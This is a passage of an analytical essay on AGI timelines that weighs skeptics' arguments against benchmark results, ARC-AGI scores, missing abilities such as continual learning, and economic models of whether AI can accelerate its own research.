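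Two groups of tasks provide little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of that data. The tasks may also have become harder, since researchers tend to give a model harder work after seeing it succeed, so real progress could be faster than the success rates suggest. But the result agrees with Naam's finding that reliable performance at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend would predict. Models have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

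### Results that are harder to dismiss

A skeptic who blames high scores on leaks, bad tests or optimization must also explain successes that these don't account for. Sarma and colleagues recommend test sets that evaluators strictly control or refresh every month, so that memorized answers are of little use. Models have also done well on unfamiliar material. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games it had never seen, depending on the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory).

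The biggest jump came in mathematics, on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems run by Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The 2025 and 2026 scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

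But the revision can't explain much of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5% would still have solved only about 9% of the sound ones. Leaks are a better objection, because OpenAI has access to most of the problems and solutions. That is a good reason to want results on problems it has never held.

The answers to open problems can't have leaked, because nobody has found them yet. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A checked proof of a new theorem is real mathematics, even if benchmark scores overstate progress. But a list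 of successes doesn't show how often the model failed, and someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the problem it is meant to settle.

Software offers similar evidence. OpenAI says that during testing GPT-6 Astra found and exploited two security flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's browser, before anyone had reported them to its maintainers. These flaws had no answer key either. Sarma and colleagues chose unaided, multi-week software projects as a trigger for revising long timelines, and models are getting closer to completing them. Going from a horizon of one work week to four would take two doublings, or about seven months at METR's latest rate, though models would still fail half of their attempts at four-week projects.

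### The argument that survives

The best remaining version of the measurement argument is that models have real and fast-growing ability at tasks with clear instructions and quick checks, but that nobody can extrapolate this trend to nearly all paid work. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* gave the reason in 2024: the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on. If a computer can check the answers to a task, evaluators can put the task in a benchmark, and developers can use the same kind of check to reward a model during reinforcement learning. Benchmarks therefore mostly cover the work at which models improve fastest. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

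Second Thoughts lists work that hardly anyone had tried to give to an AI, such as fixing a team that performs badly. A commenter replied that the AI mostly lacks access, and that a model with the team's messages might do quite well. That is a fair reply to some of the examples, and it shows a weakness in the argument, since the skeptic doesn't know that an ability is missing if nobody has measured it. She can say that the trend is uninformative about such work, which should widen the range of dates in a forecast, but she needs separate evidence to shift that range later.

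OpenAI's research tasks provide a little of that evidence, and they show that the date depends far more on the growth rate than on the size of the gap between tests and real work. A constant 33-fold gap would add only five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. To go from 16.4 minutes to a 40-hour week, the 80% horizon has to double a little over seven times, which would take just over two years at METR's pace but about 11 years at the pace estimated from OpenAI's figures. If another year of data showed the 80% horizon on real tasks also doubling every few months, the skeptic would have to give up this argument.

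## Abilities that current systems are said to lack

Slow gains in reliability might only mean that AI systems need a few more years of the same improvement. Many skeptics make a stronger claim, that the systems lack some ability altogether and that developers don't know how to supply it. This attacks the third link in the case for near AGI, the expectation that missing abilities will arrive. The argument has four premises:

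1. General intelligence requires some ability X.
2. Current systems lack X.
3. Larger versions of current systems will still lack X.
4. Supplying X takes research, and nobody knows how long that research will take.

The first two premises don't establish when AGI will arrive, as Hassabis's short timeline shows. The third doesn't either, unless it also covers the new training methods and tools that developers are trying.

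The fourth premise supports a weaker conclusion than skeptics often draw from it. Bouchard, in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. Bouchard also writes that nobody knows when the missing research will succeed, and that it may take "much longer than 100 years". These views are hard to reconcile. If a breakthrough is equally likely in every year and the average wait is 100 years, the chance that it comes within seven years is 1 − e^(−7/100), or about 7%. For that chance to be 0.1%, the average wait would have to be about 7,000 years.

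Bouchard could reply that several abilities are missing. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, each with an average wait of 100 years, the chance of getting all three within seven years is about 0.03%. But that figure holds only if the breakthroughs are independent, and they may not be. A method that let machines learn from a few examples might also let them learn on the job and cope with surprises.

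### Continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, considers the lack of continual learning a major obstacle to replacing office workers with AI. People become valuable employees by learning how a firm works and correcting their own mistakes. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, normally stay fixed once training ends. Patel compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next.

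The complaint was still current in December 2026. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that firms must guide their models repeatedly, "as though they were new employees." Mark Girolami, a founder of the company it describes, has a commercial interest in the problem because he sells a remedy. But he thinks the problem comes mainly from how developers design and deploy the systems, and not necessarily from a fundamental limit.

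Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a more demanding standard. He thinks an intelligent system should learn throughout its life from the consequences of its own actions, instead of mainly imitating text that people wrote. A searchable file of past conversations doesn't meet that standard, because a system can look up what went wrong last time without becoming more skilled. Bouchard gives an anecdotal example from the video game StarCraft II. Some top players suspected that the win rate of DeepMind's program AlphaStar stopped rising because the few opponents at its level played it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses, while the program learned nothing from them.

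Researchers can already update a trained model, though not in the way an employee learns. A team at Georgia Tech invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, so that no model could know them, and used a second model to turn them into news articles and practice questions. Inc. Russia reports that further training on this material raised one model's accuracy on questions about the events to 79%, compared with 54% for a competing method. Ordinary search still worked better for exact figures.

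In a more ambitious experiment, a model edited its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers gave a mid-sized model its weights, some graded mathematics answers and a place to run code. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody appears to have replicated the result.

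So the second premise still holds for continual learning, but there is little evidence for a long delay. The best test would compare a system's work on its hundredth day in a job with its work on the first, without anyone retraining it or rewriting its instructions in between. If successive models showed no improvement on that test, the skeptic would have evidence for the third premise too.

### Models of the physical world

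A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. Yann LeCun, the founding director of New York University's Center for Data Science, argues that text contains too little of what people know about objects and movement for a language model to acquire a good world model. Video contains more but is harder to learn from. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word, but the next second of a video could vary in countless ways, most of them unimportant.

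NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can practise for millions of steps and still meet something new when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. Wang, LeCun and two colleagues developed a way for a world model to correct such mismatches while it is planning. According to the same newsletter, even sophisticated models can struggle to describe a hand's movements in videos of stroke patients.

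Language models do seem able to model simpler worlds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in games it had never seen, GPT-6 Astra wrote compact rules for how objects behaved and used them to plan. When it could also run code, it wrote programs to predict how guards would move in a maze and checked the predictions against what happened. These results refute the broad claim that a system trained largely on text can't build a world model at all, but they don't refute LeCun's narrower claim, because the games have fixed rules and no friction, glare or slippery hands.

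LeCun's argument is much stronger under the two survey definitions of AGI, which include physical trades, than under OpenAI's. A system with poor physical skills might meet OpenAI's definition if enough valuable work is done on computers.

### Reliability on unfamiliar tasks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail when a task differs from those they trained on. In a talk reported by R&D World, he gave examples of models that mislabel the parts of an elephant, draw five hands when asked for three and produce dangerous wiring diagrams. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has similarly observed that the best models can solve complex mathematical problems but struggle with "some very dumb problems." People in the industry call this unevenness jaggedness.

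Greg Brockman accepts the description but not the long timeline. He told an interviewer in 2026 that OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He expects systems to remain uneven, but he also expects their weakest performance to improve until it is good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. Marcus would need more than examples to rebut this, because people make silly mistakes too, developers can fix each mistake that becomes famous, and a list of failures doesn't show how often a system fails. Like Landgrebe and Smith, he would need to specify how unfamiliar a task must be before performance drops, and measure the drop. He would also need to show that the drop persists from one generation of models to the next. The slow growth of the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's research tasks is better evidence for his view than the elephant example.

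Marcus's preferred remedy is to combine neural networks with other methods, such as explicit rules. There is some evidence that this helps. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. When combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. But if hybrids are the answer, the fourth premise weakens, because researchers already know where to look. Language models that write and run their own code, as Astra did in the maze, are arguably hybrids already.

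### Learning from few examples

Bouchard's main argument is that machines need far more experience than people do to learn the same skill. To reach the top league of StarCraft II, AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously assumes that a human professional has played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years of play. Even then, the human learned more than 2,500 times as fast.

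If machines always needed that much experience, they could never learn work that leaves few records. Bouchard's example is psychotherapy, where privacy keeps recordings so scarce that professors struggle to find enough for their students, let alone for a program that needs thousands of times as many. More computing power won't produce those recordings. This is the most convincing case for the third premise, because it gives a reason why the shortage should last.

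But AlphaStar was trained only on StarCraft, while a language model starts a new task with a great deal of general knowledge. How much more experience the model needs is a separate question. The best-known attempt to measure this was François Chollet's benchmark series, ARC-AGI.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In rough form, his idea is

intelligence ≈ (skill gained × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience),

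averaged over many tasks. A chess program that has played millions of games can therefore be very skilled without being very intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation that he co-founded to run the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The first two versions consist of puzzles with colored grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 was designed to be harder for AI without being much harder for people, and each of its puzzles was solved by at least two members of the public. Both versions give solvers all the information they need at the start.

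ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, the games rely on basic ideas such as cause and effect and object permanence, and leave out language and trivia. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with the number people use, so a model can't do well by trying everything.

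### What the ARC-AGI records show

When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, language models that answered without first reasoning scored 0%, and the best reasoning systems scored about 3%. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that the series exposed gaps that do not close spontaneously through "scaling up". About fourteen months later, the record on ARC-AGI-2 was over 90%. ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March 2026. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own method of managing its memory.

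With OpenAI's memory settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the games' levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had guessed that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than people. The result is strong evidence against the claim that machines need thousands of times as much experience as people to learn anything new.

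A skeptic can still object to the cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while people were paid about $12.78 for each game they attempted. According to The Decoder, the project planned about a hundred games for the benchmark. If Astra's run covered that many, it cost about $190 a game, some 15 times as much as a person. If it covered fewer, the cost per game was higher. But the slowest decline in prices that Epoch AI found was ninefold a year, and at that rate a 15-fold gap would close in about 15 months.

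A more serious objection is that the standard harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to write and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every turn. Letting the model keep its reasoning, and summarizing old material instead of deleting it, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but a person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also play badly.

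The settings matter more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory settings and its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best standard score. It also notes that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which are often compared, came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. ARC Prize still uses the standard harness because it thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to remember.

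A fair comparison also needs a fair human score. When ARC Prize says humans score 100%, it means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person does. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

The best remaining objection concerns what counts as experience. Astra learns faster than most people if only moves within the game count, but in training it read more than anyone could in thousands of lifetimes. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde tried to measure learning without that advantage by training a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. The network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, far below people. But people also have a head start, from evolution and from years of seeing and handling things.

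For most definitions of AGI, the number of moves a model needs within the game is a better measure than its total experience, because an employer cares more about how many examples of her own work a model needs than about how long it trained beforehand. Total experience does matter in fields such as psychotherapy, where general training may have left out most of what a practitioner knows. The games can't measure how well a model would cope in those fields. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

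### Predictions about what AI could not do

The table includes predictions and general claims about limits. Some have failed, while others still appear to hold.

| Claim | Made | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals" (Bender and Koller) | 2020 | Failed within the year |
| AI would need many more actions than people to solve new games (ARC Prize) | Before March 2026 | Failed in September 2026 |
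| A million times more data and compute might not give language models one correct new idea in any field (Bouchard) | November 2025 | Overtaken within a year |
| Models in use don't keep learning on the job as people do (Patel) | 2025 | Still broadly true |
| Neural networks are unreliable outside familiar tasks (Marcus) | 1998 | Partly true, with large exceptions |
| Not even 100,000 AI agents could build a company like Nvidia (Huang) | 2026 | Still true |

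The clearest counterexample to Bouchard's claim came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. This conjecture about prime numbers had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two outside groups certified both the statement and the proof. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

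A skeptic can point out that a person supplied part of the idea. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar result and replaced a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. But Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in those parts. The date surprised even people who thought a proof was possible. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to stand until 2035.

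Developers did not increase compute a million-fold in that year. So either the models could already produce new ideas when Bouchard wrote, or they gained the ability through something other than scale alone. Bouchard may have been right that scaling wasn't enough, but that did not mean the ability was far off.

The failed claims are mostly about tasks that fit in a single session and have results a computer can check. These tasks are the easiest to train on. A claim that AI has *never* done something is also easy to refute, because one success is enough. The surviving claims are about dependable work over months, where feedback is slow and the situation keeps changing.

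That difference only partly supports the skeptic, since a claim can also survive because nobody has tested it. No experiment has given 100,000 agents the money and legal standing to start a chip company. Other claims survive because they are matters of judgment. *AI #196*, for example, describes AI systems as still "remarkably bad" at writing, but readers disagree about what good prose is. The skeptic should give most weight to surviving claims that researchers have tried to refute.

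### When a new test is fair

ARC Prize has a good defence for replacing its benchmark twice as AI systems improved, although this can look like moving the goalposts. In January 2025, before it released ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) announced that it would use future versions to try to shrink the gap between people and machines towards zero, and that AGI does not exist as long as such a gap remains. It doesn't follow that AGI exists as soon as machines match people on one test.

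The games in ARC-AGI-3 also test exploration, which the earlier grid puzzles couldn't do because they supply all the information a solver needs, according to notes on a 2025 talk by the foundation's Greg Kamradt (AI Engineer, 2025). Case and Danger report that ARC-AGI-4 will be about open-ended innovation, which the current games don't cover.

A skeptic evades the evidence when she uses a new test to avoid changing her forecast. Chollet once said that language models were a dead end for AGI and that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Suppose a skeptic was 80% confident that he was right about the dead end (odds of 4 to 1), and thought such models had a 5% chance of mastering ARC-AGI-3 within six months if he was right and a 30% chance if he was wrong. Once Astra mastered it, her confidence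 should have fallen to 40% (odds of 4 to 6). She may then propose a harder test, but her forecast should start from 40%.

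## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Someone may discover how to supply whatever ability today's systems lack, and the discovery may come sooner if AI does much of the research. Many short timelines depend on this. Chips, power and money can't keep growing at their recent rates for long after 2030, so progress can stay fast only if something else drives it. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The scenario AI 2027 relies on it, and Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading laboratory's workforce, counting AI systems, will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands.

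METR (2026) found that some writers apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can develop its own successor without people, and adds that "we are not there yet." Hardly anyone disputes that AI already helps researchers, but people disagree about self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as progress that speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a growing role for AI in research doesn't establish this kind of acceleration.

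Skeptics doubt it because new ideas get harder to find, experiments need scarce compute, and research includes tasks that AI does poorly.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists use a simple model of this problem. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little compute it needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

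growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they have already made some of the easiest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicate text from training data.

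Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Twice as efficient software can run twice as many automated researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β.

If λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year, the second takes about ten months and the third about eight, because each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 4.7 years. In the model, A becomes infinite after 5.3 years, though physical limits would intervene first. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and ten doublings take 30 years. Automated researchers keep improving the software in this case too, but each doubling speeds up their research by less than it raises the difficulty of the next.

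The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative effort. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1. The table lists the published estimates Tadepalli collected and Tadepalli's own.

| Software studied | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI models, mainly the compute needed to run them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
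| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most central estimates are slightly above 1, and most ranges include values above and below it. This evidence doesn't show that the loop will die out, but a skeptic can object that laboratories' computing power grew over the same years as their staff. If part of the improvement came from bigger experiments, an estimate that counts only staff overstates what researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of computing power.

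Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by counting compute as well as people. They assume that algorithms and research inputs both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. But they list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, which would give a return of about 2.1.

### Compute for experiments

The simple model treats research effort as a single quantity, but researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, split research effort into labor and research compute. In their model, σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the condition for acceleration is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labor's share of the research has to exceed β. With a share of one half, the accelerating example above no longer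 accelerates, because 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.4, which is less than its β of 0.5.

If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights for labor and compute, an unlimited supply of automated researchers would only double research effort. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

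The estimates of σ come from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the firms used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, which implies that labor and compute replace each other easily. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those have become more expensive. Allowing for this gives σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

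The same 27 observations therefore support both sides, and neither result is solid. One check, which calculated compute prices differently, lowered the first estimate to 0.89, which is below 1 and so favors the skeptic. The second estimate has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also in doubt, since an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite attributes 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

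Automated researchers might also need fewer large experiments, because they could choose them more carefully or learn from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size test. But some improvements work only at large scale, as Erdil argues. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If better algorithms help mainly with larger training runs, they can't fully make up for a shortage of chips. Revenue from better AI can buy more chips, but that feedback loop is slower because someone has to build them.

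### Tasks that AI does poorly

In a hypothetical 100-day research project, people spend 90 days writing and debugging code and 10 days deciding what to try and judging the results. If AI did the coding instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so automating the coding alone can speed it up at most tenfold. If AI did the coding ten times as fast as people, the project would take 19 days, a speed-up of only about fivefold.

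According to Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint.

The tenfold limit can rise in two ways. First, a laboratory can partly replace scarce judgment with cheap labor, for instance by trying a hundred ideas instead of picking the best one. In Tadepalli's model, automating 90% of tasks gives a tenfold limit only if extra work on one task can't make up for less work on another. With the moderate substitution Tadepalli assumes, the limit is more than 300-fold, though reaching it would take unlimited AI labor. Second, AI can take over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates from METR's time horizons that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.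 One doubling would cut the human share from 10% to 4%, which would raise the limit from tenfold to 25-fold even with no substitution between tasks.

Self-sustaining acceleration in this model requires two returns to be above 1. Efficiency has to improve fast enough to keep adding automated researchers, and automation has to spread fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't stall progress. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for automation. Both were above 1 in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs from ranges covering the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which gives skeptics reason to think the figure is too high. It also leaves out full automation and the extra gains from AI with better judgment than any human researcher, which gives optimists reason to think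 it is too low.

The 3.45 is less securely above the threshold than it looks, because it relies on METR's horizons at 50% success, which grow quickly. If the 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks really doubles only every 19 months, Tadepalli's formula gives a return from automation of about 0.8, which is below the threshold. A skeptic who trusts the rough 19-month figure has a reason to expect human work to remain the bottleneck.

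AI may also run out of the tasks it does well. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI to a robot that picks only the apples within reach. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and Shetty therefore think AI could cause a growth spurt that ends when the easy improvements run out.

They also consider an acceleration that stays narrow. Software could rapidly get better at mathematics, optimizing algorithms and other work that can be checked quickly, without getting much better at the rest of the work in the economy. By Open Philanthropy's definition, that software would not be AGI. But it might also discover how to learn from few examples, and then the acceleration wouldn't stay narrow.

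### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the loop is, measuring ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One extra point takes about 17% more effective compute. If the return to research is 1, each point has to raise research effort by about the same percentage for the loop to sustain itself. They put the threshold at 15%.

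Cunningham and colleagues then compared two Claude models 16 points apart. When the weaker model came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and passing the threshold would have taken roughly tenfold. The researchers think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

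However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each point would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. METR's note on the research says the evidence for the various bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that its authors "cannot rule out" a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic has published a more direct measure, an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. The company used its own models for the ratings and published neither the list of tasks nor the rating for each, so outsiders can't check them.

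However, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. These findings are consistent, because making 26% of the work instant in a simple chain of tasks speeds up the whole by at most 35%.

Estimates differ on how much AI would have to raise researchers' productivity to double the pace of AI development. Anthropic estimated that it would take productivity gains about ten times as large as those it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes that to mean about 40-fold and guesses that fivefold would be enough. In the chain model, the whole difference can come from uncertainty about how much of the total time goes to researchers' work, rather than to things like waiting for experiments to finish. A 40-fold speed-up of researchers'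 work doubles the overall pace if that work takes 51% of the time, and a fivefold speed-up does so if it takes 63%.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". It meant a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in October its agents were still failing at most tasks of four to eight hours, so the intern probably fails at most tasks of several days.

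OpenAI is using more AI in its research. Its median researcher spent almost nothing per day on AI in February and about $600 per day in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. But spending measures only effort. If research effort has surged while algorithms have improved no faster, the return to research is lower than the older figures suggest.

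Tests of whole research projects favour the skeptic, but they are small. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, which is the easiest part to automate, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects can't establish a failure rate, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please.

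METR ran another test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, human contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each further 1% took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR let six models continue from a recent record with up to $10,000 of compute, but they made only small contributions.

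There is also evidence against the claim that AI lacks research judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, while models from 2025 won only half the time. Choosing well at one step is easier than directing a project for months, but AI systems apparently have some judgment.

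In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. This interpretation is too pessimistic about success rates but more accurate about reliability.

### Why a speed-up may come late

Proponents can answer that nobody should expect a visible acceleration yet, because most of the speed-up from automating a chain of tasks comes near the end. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed. Going from 90% to 95% also doubles it, as does going from 95% to 97.5%.

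In Anthropic's index, for example, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell by a quarter between February and August 2026, from about 99% to 74%. If that share kept falling by a quarter of its remaining value every six months, and Claude did its own share instantly, the maximum overall speed-up would be twofold in spring 2027 and tenfold in early 2030. A forecaster who saw only a modest acceleration in 2026 could therefore be wrong to expect the same for 2030.

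The calculation is generous, because "leads" doesn't mean "does instantly" and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because the trend shows no sign of flattening. But a curve can look exponential before it levels off, so this is weak evidence about the final tenth of the work. The reply does work against skeptics who treat the lack of a twofold acceleration so far as proof that none is coming. But it also means that today's figures give proponents little support, since their theory predicts little visible effect until late.

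### Measurements that would decide the matter

The most useful measurement would be how fast AI software is becoming more efficient, separately from the growth in compute. Estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli calculates that knowing it alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. An explosion never occurred in the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates, but it occurred in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Laboratories could help by publishing how much compute they used for each AI model since 2024.

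Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing whether compute is a bottleneck by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, compute is already the constraint.

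A randomized trial could also give some teams a newer model and others an older one, with the same compute, and count the improvements that still work at full scale. Lines of code would be a poor measure. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, yet the company's research had not doubled in speed. Redwood Research explains in a post that such figures mislead because AI lets people produce a lot of code of very little value with little effort.

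Sarma and colleagues would revise long timelines if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's index, that could happen in 2027. But a commenter at Redwood Research objects that measures of the share of work automated ignore how AI changes which work a company does. In the chain model, automating half the work only doubles the speed. A better reason to revise long timelines would be a trial showing that, with compute held fixed, each extra point on the capabilities index raises validated research output by 15% or more. The skeptic's case would become much stronger if laboratories kept multiplying their spending on automated researchers for two more years while their software's efficiency improved no faster than before.

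## Evidence from work, firms and financial markets

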